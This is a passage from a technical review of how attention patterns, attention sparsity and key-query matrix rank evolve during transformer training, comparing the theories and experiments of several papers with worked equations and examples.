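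Tian and colleagues tested this on Syn-Small, a synthetic task with two classes and 30 tokens. The classes share ten tokens and have ten distinct tokens each, with different frequencies. They trained the model on 128-token sequences using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. With both learning rates at 1, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens. Raising the decoder's rate to 10 made training converge faster but left attention less sparse, as predicted. With the Adam optimiser, the head attended to different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on the learning rate, which the theory does not explain.

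Tian and colleagues also tested larger versions of the task, called Syn-Medium, and measured the entropy of attention over the distinct tokens, which is high when attention is spread out. Entropy fell as the attention learning rate $\eta_Z$ rose. Raising the decoder learning rate $\eta_Y$ increased entropy only once $\eta_Y$ was more than about twice $\eta_Z$. They attribute this threshold to their assumption that the decoder learns faster than attention.

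Vashisht and Ramaswamy dropped that premise in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* and still found that the ratio of the two rates controls sharpness. Each of their $K$ classes has $b$ distinct tokens, all equally frequent, so there is no scanning among them. The vectors of the common tokens average to zero. Both merged matrices start at zero and train together. Let $s$ be the score of the distinct tokens, $\alpha$ their total attention and $x$ the strength of the value-output matrix. Dividing the two growth equations by each other gives

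$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}\cdot\frac{K-1}{Kb}\,(1-\alpha)\,x$$

Until the distinct tokens have nearly all the attention, the score $s$ therefore grows like the learning-rate ratio times $x^2$. Since $x$ grows like $\ln t$, $s$ grows like $(\ln t)^2$. Integrating the same equation beyond that point gives much slower growth, like $\ln \ln t$. In scan and snap, $B(t)$ grows at this same rate after the snap, although the two models treat common tokens differently.

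In a simulation with five distinct and 50 common positions per sequence, attention spread evenly would put about 9 per cent on the distinct positions. With a learning-rate ratio of 100, attention on them ended close to 100 per cent. With a ratio of 0.01, it stayed near 9 per cent, but the loss still went to zero. A model can therefore solve the task without forming a sharp pattern, which limits what an observer can infer from an attention pattern about the evidence a model uses.

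The same intervention works in somewhat more realistic models. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained a six-layer model on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and multiplied only the learning rate of the key and query weights by 20. The share of examples with most of their attention on the relevant tokens rose from 13 to 43 per cent, while the F1 score on held-out questions rose only from 56.1 to 56.9. In a one-layer model trained to detect hate speech, multiplying that rate by 30 raised the share from zero to 44 per cent and accuracy from 55.7 to 56.9 per cent. These models used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the effect does not depend on plain gradient descent. But the relevant tokens came from the datasets' annotations and need not be distinct in the theory's sense.

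Their results also point to a limitation of analyses that merge the query and key matrices and the value and output matrices, since real transformers train all four separately. In a synthetic task with equal learning rates, a model with four separate matrices often predicted correctly with weak attention on the distinct tokens, while a model with both pairs merged mostly attended to them strongly. Vashisht and Ramaswamy show that training two matrices as a product resembles training the merged matrix with a learning rate that rises over time. Separate value and output matrices therefore make the decoder learn faster as training proceeds, which should leave attention less sparse under the scan and snap account.

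### How far the premises can bend

**A much faster decoder.** In *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that a fast decoder can emerge without anyone imposing it. Their one-layer model has to detect whether a text contains both of two target words. Every text also contains a third word. The model trains separate query, key and value matrices together with a linear feed-forward layer, starting from random values.

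In a short first phase, the feed-forward layer learns to treat the target words as evidence for a positive answer and the ever-present word as evidence against. By the end of this phase, it classifies every training example correctly, though the attention scores have hardly moved. In the second phase, the scores between the two target words rise and their scores for the ever-present word fall. This is close to the discriminative bias, but the proof requires a wide network and irrelevant words that each occur at most once in the training set. The feed-forward layer keeps changing in the second phase, so Yang and colleagues cannot treat it as fixed while attention learns. Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction*, avoid this problem by training the feed-forward layer before the attention layer.

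**Weakly correlated classes.** The proof that distinct tokens gain score requires the mixtures $f_n$ to overlap, but only slightly. Tian and colleagues state this as limits on the eigenvalues of a matrix of overlaps. The largest must be below $1/K$ in size, and none may be smaller than $6/\sqrt{M}$. Both can hold only if $M > 36K^2$. For $K = 10$ that means more than 3,600 tokens, but the simulation used 1,000. Syn-Small would need more than 144 tokens and has 30. A vocabulary of 50,272 would allow at most 37 possible next tokens, far fewer than in ordinary text.

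If every pair of classes overlaps equally, the condition becomes much stricter, and ten classes would require a vocabulary of more than 291,600 tokens. These limits are sufficient for the proof, but attention can narrow without them. It narrowed as predicted in the Syn-Small experiment, which broke the limits and used equal learning rates and ten common tokens. This result gives the mechanism some support but does not test the theorem under its own conditions.

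When classes overlap, a training step for one class also changes the decoder's output for the others. Tian and colleagues alter the decoder's gradient to remove this interference, so their solution does not describe plain gradient descent exactly. They argue that if all pairs of classes overlap by the same amount $\rho$, the ordinary gradient has the same effect with a learning rate smaller by a factor of $1-\rho$. With ten classes, the limits on the eigenvalues keep $\rho$ below about 0.011 where the theorem applies, so the correction would be around 1 per cent. It could matter much more for heavily overlapping classes.

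**A single common token.** Distinct tokens gain score however many common tokens there are, but the proof that a common token loses score assumes there is only one. Tian and colleagues extend that proof to several common tokens in a symmetric case, where all classes share one query token, their distinct tokens have matching frequencies, and each common token is equally frequent in every class. Real function words do not meet the last condition. For example, "on" may well occur more often before "stage" than before "sea", which would make it some evidence about the next token.

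The strict definition of a distinct token is also a problem in a large body of text, where almost any word eventually occurs with more than one next token. Tian and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a token that looks distinct by accident in a small dataset turns out to be common in a larger one and loses its attention. But the two categories leave out tokens that are good but not conclusive evidence of the next token. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the categories with a graded quantity, which multiplies how well a token discriminates between next tokens by how often it occurs. It also adds a nonlinear feed-forward layer and predicts that attention then spreads out again after narrowing. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) also describes attention learning in several stages.

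The model assumes that the next token determines the query token, so "sea" always follows "the" and never "deep". One probability table per next token can therefore describe all the data. The model also lacks a residual connection, so the query token can affect the prediction only through the attention scores. As a result, a token must be distinct among all next tokens, even those that never follow the same query. Tian and colleagues sketch a version with a residual connection, in which a token needs to be distinct only among next tokens that share its query. "Ship" could then help predict "sea" after "the" even if it also occurred with other next tokens after other queries. This version is much closer to real text, but they leave the full analysis for later work.

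The theory assumes that sequences are infinitely long and carry no positional information. It can include position in a limited way, as a fixed bonus added to each score, which gives certain tokens a head start. Some real position schemes work like this. The assumption of infinite length is harder to justify for tokens of similar frequency. Tian and colleagues prove a bound under which a token's share of a 128-token sequence lies within 0.12 of its probability 95 per cent of the time. Under the same bound, a margin of 0.01, enough to tell 0.2 from 0.18 in a single sequence, would require about 18,000 tokens. Training averages over many sequences, so the preference may still emerge from shorter ones, but the theorems do not cover that case.

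### Narrowing on WikiText

Tian and colleagues also trained ordinary one-layer and three-layer transformers, with embeddings and separate weight matrices, on the WikiText2 dataset of Wikipedia articles. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 5. In both models, attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed constant. In one-layer models, higher learning rates led to lower attention entropy after training, as the theory predicts when both rates rise together.

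These runs broadly support the claim that attention narrows and that the narrowing slows, but they are weak evidence for the mechanism. The reported measures do not show whether the favoured tokens were distinctive or whether rarer tokens lost attention first. Attention could also have frozen because the remaining tokens had become equally useful.

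## Whether attention keeps narrowing or spreads out again

In scan and snap, attention never stops narrowing, though after the snap it narrows too slowly to see. This conclusion depends on which other parts of the model are trained. With a fixed readout, attention keeps moving towards selected tokens, but a nonlinear feed-forward layer or trainable token embeddings can make it spread out again.

### Narrowing without end

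*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies narrowing without dividing tokens into distinct and common ones. Its model classifies sequences with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. All sequences share one trainable query vector $p$, so token $t$ of sequence $i$ has the attention score $p^\top k_{it}$, where $k_{it}$ is its key. The model's output is the dot product of a fixed vector $v$ with the attention-weighted average of the tokens $x_{it}$. The quantity $\gamma_{it} = y_i v^\top x_{it}$ measures how far token $t$ moves the output towards the correct label, and it stays constant during training because $v$ is fixed.

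The loss falls as the weighted average of the tokens' usefulness rises. This average is highest when the most useful token has all the weight, but a softmax gives a token a weight of 1 only if its score exceeds the others by an infinite amount. If some query vector gives the most useful token the highest score in every sequence, scaling that vector up brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit, but no finite vector reaches it.

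The direction of growth comes from a separation problem. Let $\alpha_i$ be the token selected in sequence $i$. The problem is to find the shortest vector that puts its score at least 1 above every other score:

$$\min_p \lVert p\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad p^\top(k_{i\alpha_i}-k_{it}) \ge 1 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all } t\neq\alpha_i$$

Among vectors of equal length, the one in the solution's direction maximizes the margin, which is the smallest gap between the selected token's score and any other token's score. The problem has the same form as a support vector machine, a classical method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

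Suppose a sequence has three tokens, and the most useful one has key (−0.1, 1) while the others have keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution is approximately $p = (-0.099, 0.990)$, which gives the most useful token a score 1 higher than the token at (0, 0) and 1.10 higher than the token at (1, 0). Its attention weight is 0.588. Multiplying $p$ by 5 raises the weight to 0.989, and multiplying by 10 raises it to 0.9999.

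The margin matters because the weight left on an unselected token shrinks exponentially with its score gap. Once $p$ is long, the token with the smallest gap accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. If $p$ is scaled up 20 times, a token whose gap was 1 keeps about 55 times as much weight as one whose gap was 1.2. The best direction for a very long $p$ is therefore the one that maximizes the smallest gap.

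Tarzanagh and colleagues proved this in general only for the regularisation path, the series of vectors that minimise the loss as the limit on their length rises. That proof assumes only that each sequence has one token more useful than the rest. For gradient descent, they proved that $p$ grows without bound from any starting point if all the tokens in each sequence except the most useful one are equally useful. Their proof that gradient descent converges to the best max-margin direction from any starting point covers only a single training sequence.

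With more sequences, or tokens of unequal usefulness, gradient descent can select a token that isn't the best one. The selected token only needs to be more useful than the tokens whose scores trail it by exactly 1 in the solution. If $p$ starts with a large enough norm and close enough to the direction of such a solution, it converges to that direction, even if a token that trails by more than 1 is better.

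These results also apply to a merged key-query matrix with a fixed query because, when the step sizes match, its updates follow those of $p$ exactly. They do not cover full self-attention, where each token supplies its own query. When $v$ is also trained, Tarzanagh and colleagues have results only for the regularisation path. There, if the classifier separates a sequence by more than the minimum margin, the selected token only has to rank first, with no required margin over the other tokens.

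### Why an endless process looks frozen

A pattern can look frozen while its scores still grow. Take two tokens whose usefulness differs by 1 and whose keys lie a distance of 1 apart, and let the loss be minus the output. If $g$ is the gap between their scores and $a = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the attention on the better token, gradient flow from even attention gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = a(1-a), \qquad e^{g} + 2g - e^{-g} = t$$

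Attention reaches 0.9 at time 13, 0.99 at time 108, 0.999 at time 1,013 and 0.9999 at about 10,017. Each additional nine takes roughly ten times as long. The step from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the output by less than 0.001, so attention would appear to have stopped moving, although the gap between the attention scores keeps growing like $\ln t$. The softmax alone causes this slowdown. In scan and snap, the decoder's shrinking errors slow attention further.

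A simulation by Tarzanagh and colleagues showed the difference between slow growth and a true stop. With ordinary gradient descent, the length of $p$ levelled off because the gradients had almost vanished. Attention narrowed to a single token per sequence sooner with normalised gradient descent, which takes steps of constant length however small the gradient is.

They also trained a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, for 400 epochs on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. They measured sparsity by the inverse of the sum of squared attention weights, which is 256 when all 256 patches get equal attention and 1 when one patch gets all of it. Attention became sparser as the last layer's key-query matrix grew. This agrees with the theory but does not test the max-margin direction, since scaling up almost any set of unequal scores sharpens a softmax.

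Attention can stay spread over several tokens even when the scores grow without limit. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed a layer whose scores depend only on position and whose target output averages $K$ positions. The merged key-query matrix and the value matrix start at zero and train together. Attention converges to $1/K$ on each relevant position and zero elsewhere. This requires the relevant positions' scores to rise indefinitely above the others while the differences among the relevant scores disappear. The error in the attention pattern shrinks as one over the square root of training time, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps.

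### How a feed-forward layer can reverse the narrowing

In *JoMA*, Tian and colleagues added a residual connection and a feed-forward layer to the kind of model used in scan and snap. The attention scores $z_{ml}$ are still free numbers, one for each pair of query token $m$ and context token $l$, and the embeddings are fixed and orthogonal. Let $w_{kl}$ be the weight with which hidden neuron $k$ responds to token $l$. *JoMA* assumes that the average gradient signals reaching the neurons from above stay constant during training.

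The scores then follow directly from the feed-forward weights. The weight $w_{kl}$ changes at a rate equal to the average product of the gradient at neuron $k$ and the attention on token $l$. The score changes at the same rate multiplied by $w_{kl}$ and summed over neurons, because attending to a token matters only as much as the neurons respond to it. So $dz_{ml}/dt = \sum_k w_{kl}\, dw_{kl}/dt$, which integrates to

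$$z_{ml}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_{kl}(t)^2 + c_l$$

This is the joint law for exponential attention, which keeps the softmax's exponentials but divides by a constant instead of their sum. It resembles the conserved difference $u^2 - v^2$ in the two-weight toy problem. For softmax attention, the law gains a correction:

$$z_{ml}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \Big(w_{kl}(t)^2 - \bar b_l\,\lVert w_k(t)\rVert^2\Big) + c_l$$

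Here $\bar b_l$ is the average attention on token $l$. The derivation assumes that it stays constant, even though the theory is about how attention changes. In simulations with softmax attention and linear neurons, the law's predicted scores still correlated highly with the real ones, but neither of its two terms did so alone.

With a single linear neuron and exponential attention, narrowing never reverses. Each weight obeys $dw_l/dt = \Delta_l\, e^{w_l^2/2}$, where the constant $\Delta_l$ multiplies how well token $l$ predicts the gradient signal by how often it occurs with the query. Starting from zero, integration gives

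$$\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{w_l}{\sqrt 2}\Big) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Delta_l\, t$$

where erf is the Gauss error function, which never exceeds 1. (*JoMA* prints $w_l/2$ inside the function, but this slip does not affect the conclusion.) The token with the largest $\Delta_l$ grows without limit, and the others stop short. If a rival's $\Delta_l$ is half the leader's, its score can rise by at most 0.23. At nine tenths, the ceiling is 1.35. Scan and snap has similar ceilings for rarer distinct tokens.

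For nonlinear neurons, Tian and colleagues study inputs that fall into clusters. They fix the length of the neuron's weight vector at 1 and assume that it already lies close to one cluster's direction $\mu$. Its entries reflect how often each token occurs with the query in that cluster. Near $\mu$, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw_l}{dt} \propto (\mu_l - w_l)\, e^{w_l^2/2}$$

Each weight now has a finite target. Weights with large targets approach them faster because attention amplifies their gradients, so the weights for frequent tokens grow fastest at first and attention becomes sparse. Those weights then stop growing while the weights for rarer tokens catch up, and attention becomes denser.

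Suppose two tokens have targets 3 and 2, and both weights start at zero. If a softmax converts the scores from the joint law into attention, the first token's share rises from 0.5 to about 0.978, then falls to 0.924. The rebound is this large because the weights are large. With one neuron and the unit-length targets in the derivation, the final scores of two tokens can differ by at most 0.5, so the leading token would get at most 62 per cent of their combined attention. Several neurons with similar preferences could produce a larger effect, because the joint law adds their contributions.

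The derivation is also weaker evidence for the role of nonlinearity than it appears, because fixing the length of the weight vector would give a linear neuron a finite target too, with an equation of the same form near that target. In an appendix, Tian and colleagues find finite resting points for ReLU neurons without fixing the length, but only for certain combinations of one positive and one negative cluster, and they call the analysis tentative.

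The experiments support the predicted shape more directly. Tian and colleagues trained models on WikiText2 and WikiText103 with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Attention entropy fell and then rose in one-layer models and in the upper layers of deeper models, with a weaker effect in the lower layers. A large learning rate made attention extremely sparse, as in their earlier scan and snap experiments. The lowest validation losses came from runs where attention spread out again. In the published checkpoints of OPT-2.7B and three models from Pythia, another family of language models, the drop and rebound in attention was less pronounced. The stable rank of the feed-forward weights fell and rebounded more clearly in upper layers, and mostly fell in lower ones.

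Tian and colleagues suggest that the delay helps deeper models learn hierarchies. They describe text as a tree of hidden features, with tokens as the leaves. In a tree of depth $L$ with reliable links, two tokens whose nearest shared feature lies $H$ levels up occur together with probability about $1-H/L$. In a tree of depth 10, this probability is about 0.9 for neighbours and 0.2 for tokens that meet eight levels up. Attention links the neighbours first. A higher layer can then link the features they form before the lower layer learns the weak connection between distant tokens directly.

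They tested the assumption that neurons learn these features by training three-layer transformers on synthetic trees. With 20 classes and two children per feature, the best-matching neurons had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the lowest features and about 0.8 with those one level up. This supports the assumption but does not show that the rebound in attention caused the hierarchy to form.

### How changing embeddings sharpen and then weaken attention

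The model in *Focus and Dilution* has no feed-forward layer and, as in scan and snap, no residual connection. It trains its token embeddings together with separate query, key and output matrices. The embeddings and matrices all start with small values. The data come from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise drawn at random with fixed frequencies $\pi$.

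**Embeddings line up.** Attention is nearly even at first, so in a long sequence every query receives the same average mixture of tokens, in proportions $\pi$. The model can therefore learn little beyond the overall frequencies. The embeddings collapse onto one direction, and the length of each token's embedding along it is proportional to the token's frequency. The query and key matrices stay close to their starting size because their gradient vanishes when they are zero.

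Chen and Luo call this alignment "condensation". In their binary classifier, which writes token vectors as rows, the columns of the value matrix align with the sum of all token vectors in positive examples minus the sum in negative examples. Their proof assumes that the weights already meet certain alignment conditions. In a synthetic experiment, nearly all of these conditions came to hold within 200 steps.

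**Attention shifts to the most frequent token.** Condensation takes the Markov model to a saddle point where it predicts the frequencies $\pi$ whatever the current token is. From there, the query and key matrices grow exponentially. Because every embedding lies along the same direction, query $i$'s score for token $j$ is proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j$. Every query therefore attends most to the most frequent token, though the effect is weaker for rare queries.

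The theorem covers one frequent token and a group of equally rare ones, but the four unequal frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 illustrate the formula well. If each score equals $10\,\pi_i\pi_j$, the most frequent token receives 99.6 per cent of its own attention, 90 per cent of the second token's and 76 per cent of the rarest token's. If all scores were equal, it would receive 75 per cent of each token's attention, because it fills three quarters of the context.

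This focus is a poor pattern for the rarer queries. At the saddle, the gradient raises query $i$'s score for the most frequent token only if $\pi_i$ is greater than $\sum_j \pi_j^2$, which is 0.60 here. Only the most frequent token meets this condition. The gradient would lower the other three queries' scores for that token if they could change independently, but the shared direction makes all the scores change together. In the combined gradient on the query and key matrices, the most frequent token contributes about five times as much as the other three together, and in the opposite direction.

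**The focus weakens.** As attention grows, it changes the embeddings in turn. The theory shows that a weighted difference between the lengths of the frequent token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings grows exponentially, so they can no longer move in the same direction. The theorem does not determine which side grows, but in the experiments the rarer tokens' embeddings shrank. Because a query's scores are proportional to the length of its embedding, the rarer queries lost their strong preference for the frequent token, and their attention spread out.

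**A new direction opens.** One direction is not enough to tell the rare tokens apart. If their frequencies are exactly equal, training can reach another point where the gradient vanishes and no direction produces growth at first order. If two rare frequencies differ by a small amount $\delta$, the embeddings can leave the line they share. For a vocabulary of three tokens, and under a mild condition, they do so at a rate proportional to $\delta$, while movement within the line grows at a rate of at most order $\delta^2$. Once the new direction has grown, the remaining tokens can go through a similar sequence. The theory covers only one cycle. The claim that the cycle repeats rests on experiments and the hypothesis that the unlearned tokens form a smaller version of the original problem.

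The synthetic test used four token types with the frequencies above, sequences of 20 tokens, 256-dimensional embeddings and the Adam optimiser. Between steps 350 and 550, every query's attention to the most frequent token rose. Afterwards that token attended to itself, while the others reduced their attention to it. The embeddings of the rarer tokens shrank and later grew in new directions. When the model then learned the second token, the two rarest repeated the process. These stages appeared even though the short contexts, unequal frequencies and optimiser all depart from the theorems' assumptions. The exact frequencies are unclear, because the appendix describes them as halving from one token to the next, which does not match the values in the main text.

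The same simplified one-layer model was trained on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one WikiText example, the token "continue" lost its initial focus, attended to whitespace, lost that focus too, and finally attended to itself. Attention and embedding lengths followed similar patterns in TinyStories. The embeddings of even the most frequent tokens occasionally shrank, which the paper attributes to variation between training batches.

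These runs show that the cycle does not require Markov data, but they are weak evidence about full transformers. The current token may end up attending to itself partly because the model has no residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, that connection carries the current token to the prediction without attention, so attending to it is less useful.

### Frequent tokens are not the same as common tokens

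Scan and snap predicts that common tokens lose attention, while the focus stage predicts that the most frequent token gains it. The predictions use different properties, since a common token is one that occurs with several next tokens, however often it appears. Frequency is a token's share of the text, whether or not the token helps to predict anything. In scan and snap, a frequent token gains attention if it is distinct and loses it if it is common.

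The Markov data have no distinct tokens in this sense. In a long context, every token appears at its usual frequency regardless of which token comes next. The useful information is in the match between the current token and its copies in the context, so a token that helps one query may be useless to another.

The rest of the difference comes from which parameters are trained. Scan and Snap gives each query its own row of free scores, so the same token can score low for one query and high for another. In the Markov model, the condensed embeddings make all queries attend most to the same frequent token at first, even those whose own gradients would lower its score. If the scores were free parameters at that saddle, the rarer queries would immediately start attending less to that token. The focus therefore comes from embeddings that have not yet separated, and it weakens as they separate.

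In its linear case, *JoMA* combines predictive value and frequency in $\Delta_l$. A very frequent function word with no predictive value has $\Delta_l$ near zero and gains almost no attention.

### What determines the end state

| Theory | What trains | What attracts attention | Where attention ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin selection (Tarzanagh and colleagues) | Query vector, with a fixed readout | Tokens more useful than their closest rivals | One token per sequence |
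| Scan and snap | Free score and decoder tables | Frequent distinct tokens | One token, approached ever more slowly |
| JoMA, linear neurons (Tian and colleagues) | Free scores and feed-forward weights | Frequent, predictive tokens | One token |
| JoMA, nonlinear neurons | Free scores and feed-forward weights | Frequent tokens first, rarer ones later | Several tokens |
| *Focus and Dilution* | Embeddings, queries, keys and outputs | The most frequent token first | Mostly the current token, in the experiments |
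| Position-only attention (Zhang and colleagues) | Merged key-query matrix and values | Positions that the target averages | An even spread over those positions |

Attention keeps narrowing when one token stays more useful than the rest and its score can grow without limit. It can spread out again if the feed-forward weights reach finite targets, or if the embeddings change what a query's scores mean. The two causes are separate, since *JoMA* fixes the embeddings and the Markov model has no feed-forward layer.

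A rise in attention entropy on real text is therefore not enough to identify its cause. In *JoMA*, the same query gradually extends its attention to rarer context tokens. In the Markov model, the rarer queries lose their focus while the most frequent token keeps attending to itself. Training with frozen embeddings would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the dilution caused by changing embeddings but still allow the rebound in *JoMA*.

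## How the rank of key-query matrices grows in steps

The attention scores in *Focus and Dilution* depend on one direction at first and on more directions later. The rank of a key-query matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. For a simplified transformer that starts from tiny weights, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the rank rises by at most one at a time, with a long plateau before each rise. They also saw the rank grow in ordinary transformers, but gradually.

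### Which matrix has low rank

Let $W(t)$ be a head's key-query matrix at time $t$. A claim about low rank can refer to any of these:

- the trained matrix, $W(t)$
- the change since initialisation, $\Delta W = W(t) - W(0)$
- a single update, $W(t+1) - W(t)$

Boix-Adserà and colleagues make their claim about the rank of the change in the key-query matrix during training. A head normally starts with random weights that use every available direction, so the trained matrix can have full rank even if training has added only one direction. In their theory, the weights start close to zero, so the change is nearly the same as the trained matrix.

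Low-rank updates can add up to a high-rank change. The gradient on the query weights from one position in a text is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1. *MSign* (2026) proves that the full gradient on these weights has rank no higher than that of the matrix of hidden states, the vectors that enter the layer. But a hundred rank-1 updates can add up to a change of rank 100 if they point in different directions.

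Exact rank counts even directions with almost no effect, so experiments use the stable rank instead. It depends on the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its directions:

$$\text{stable rank}(W) = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of only 1.22. If it instead has one singular value of 3 and ten of 1, its stable rank is 2.1, so a low stable rank does not always mean few directions. For a head with 512-dimensional embeddings and 128-dimensional keys and queries, a random initial key-query matrix has rank 128 and a stable rank of about 41.

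### A race between coordinates

In the simplified transformer, every head has diagonal query, key, value and output matrices. Ignoring the scaling, the score that a query token $x$ gives to another token $y$ is then

$$s = \sum_i u_i v_i\, x_i y_i$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th key and query weights. Each nonzero product $u_iv_i$ adds 1 to the rank and lets the head compare tokens along one more coordinate of their embeddings. The value-output matrix consists of similar products. Boix-Adserà and colleagues train only these attention weights and keep the rest of the network fixed.

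Gradient flow gives the same pair of equations for every coordinate:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = g_i v_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i u_i, \qquad g_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial (u_i v_i)}$$

In the two-weight toy problem, $g$ was simply $s-uv$. Here $g_i$ depends on all the other weights, but $u_i$ and $v_i$ still share it, so $u_i^2 - v_i^2$ stays constant as before. That leaves one quantity to follow per coordinate, the sum $w_i = u_i + v_i$, which obeys

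$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = g_i w_i$$

While all the products are close to zero, $g_i$ stays close to its initial value and $w_i$ grows exponentially. If $w_i$ starts at size $\alpha$, it reaches size 1 after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/g_i$. If $g_i$ is negative, the difference $u_i - v_i$ grows in the same way and the product becomes negative.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$, and coordinates A, B and C have initial growth rates of 2, 1 and 0.5. Since $\log(1/\alpha) \approx 6.9$, A becomes active near $t = 3.5$. At their initial rates, B would follow at 6.9 and C at 13.8. But $g_i$ measures how much the loss would fall if product $i$ grew from the current weights, and A's growth corrects part of the error, which can make B or C more or less useful. Their activation times therefore depend on the new gradient.

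The table adds a coordinate D with an initial rate of zero, and assumes a set of new rates after A has settled.

| Coordinate | Initial rate | Size at $t=3.5$ | New rate | Active at, if the new rate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.032 | 0.2 | 20.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 8.1 |

D becomes active next, although it did not grow at first and B is already 32 times larger. The rates then change again, so the times for B and C are provisional.

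In an attention head, D could be an entry of the key-query matrix. While a head's value-output entries are all zero, the head outputs nothing, whatever its attention pattern, so its key-query entries have a growth rate of exactly zero. The first entry to become active must therefore belong to a value-output matrix, and a head's key-query matrix cannot gain rank until its value-output matrix has. For diagonal weights, the equations imply that values learn before attention scores.

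A coordinate whose growth rate changes sign must first undo its earlier growth. The product $(u_i+v_i)(u_i-v_i)$ keeps its initial size of about $\alpha^2$, so while $u_B+v_B$ grows to 0.032, $u_B-v_B$ shrinks to about 0.00003. From there, B would need another 3.5 units of time to become active with a positive $u_Bv_B$ if its rate were 1, but 10.4 units to become active with a negative $u_Bv_B$ if its rate were −1.

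### The theorem and its toy experiment

Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe this race as an algorithm. At each stage, the algorithm computes the growth rates at the current resting point and finds the coordinate that will reach size 1 first. It then trains this coordinate together with the already active ones until they settle at a new resting point. They prove that gradient flow follows this sequence as $\alpha \to 0$. Each plateau lasts for a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, while the time spent moving between plateaus does not depend on $\alpha$, so the loss curve approaches a staircase when time is measured in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$.

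At most one coordinate in the whole network becomes active at each stage, so the rank of a particular head's key-query matrix may not increase for many stages. Coordinates can also drop out when others become active, which lowers the rank.

In a toy experiment, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained one diagonal head to imitate another with random weights. The data were 1,000 sequences of ten tokens, each token a 50-dimensional Gaussian vector, and the loss was squared error. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to $10^{-32}$. Plateaus and drops were already visible at $\alpha = 0.01$ and became sharper as $\alpha$ shrank. The entries of both matrices became active one after another and stayed active.

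### Where ordinary transformers break the premises

The theorem holds in the limit as the initial weight scale $\alpha$ goes to 0. It gives no general threshold for how small $\alpha$ must be, because that depends on how close the growth rates are. If two coordinates have rates of 2 and 1.9, the slower one has size $\alpha^{0.05}$ when the faster one becomes active. At $\alpha = 0.001$ this is 0.71, so the two become active at nearly the same time. Keeping the slower one below 0.1 would require $\alpha$ below $10^{-20}$. A large network has thousands of coordinates, and many of their rates are likely to be close, so at realistic initial sizes the steps could merge into gradual growth.

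The proof assumes that no two coordinates become active at the same time. A layer with several heads breaks this assumption in the first stage. Before any key-query entry is active, every head attends evenly and computes the same average, so the $i$-th value-output entry has the same growth rate in every head, and the matching entries become active together. The toy experiment avoids this by using a single head.

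Each resting point must be a strict local minimum when only the active coordinates can move. It can still be a saddle point of the full loss, since changing an inactive coordinate may lower it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested this condition in the toy problem at $\alpha = 10^{-32}$. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the active weights at five random times, and the weights quickly returned to their earlier trajectory. Smaller noise at the start of a new stage did not change where the weights settled.

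Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, can break this condition. If a context always has the same next token, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. If one token follows in 80 per cent of cases and a single alternative follows in the rest, the loss is lowest when the first token's logit exceeds the alternative's by a finite amount, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Boix-Adserà and colleagues exclude losses with exponential-like tails from their theory, but suggest that regularisation might allow the theory to cover them.

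A diagonal weight matrix fixes the possible directions in advance, whereas real training also has to find them. Chen and Luo show that a similar difference in growth rates separates the singular directions of full matrices, at least for the first direction. The singular values of their fixed matrix $F$ set how fast the keys and queries grow in each direction. Suppose the two largest singular values are 2 and 1, and both components of the query and key matrices start at 0.001. When the leading component reaches 1, the next has reached only 0.032. In the product of the two matrices, the corresponding values are 1 and 0.001.

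Chen and Luo prove that the query and key matrices, divided by their own norms, approach rank 1, or a higher rank if several leading singular values of $F$ are equal. They also saw this collapse in experiments on synthetic and real data. The collapse starts from small, random, full-rank matrices, so the rank of the normalised matrices falls in this phase. Because the theory holds $F$ fixed, it does not describe how the matrices could gain further directions later.

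The theorem requires the network to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU activations but allows GELU, the smoother activation that vision transformers use. It also requires gradient flow and fixed feed-forward layers, whereas the experiments on full models use ordinary optimisers and train every layer.

### Stable rank in vision transformers and GPT-2

Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained full models from their default initialisation, using cross-entropy loss and no weight decay or dropout. They tracked the stable rank of the change in each head's key-query matrix and value-output matrix. The smaller vision transformer had six layers with eight heads each, and the same embedding and key sizes as the random head in the example above.

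| Model | Data | Optimiser and base learning rate | Epochs | Stable rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
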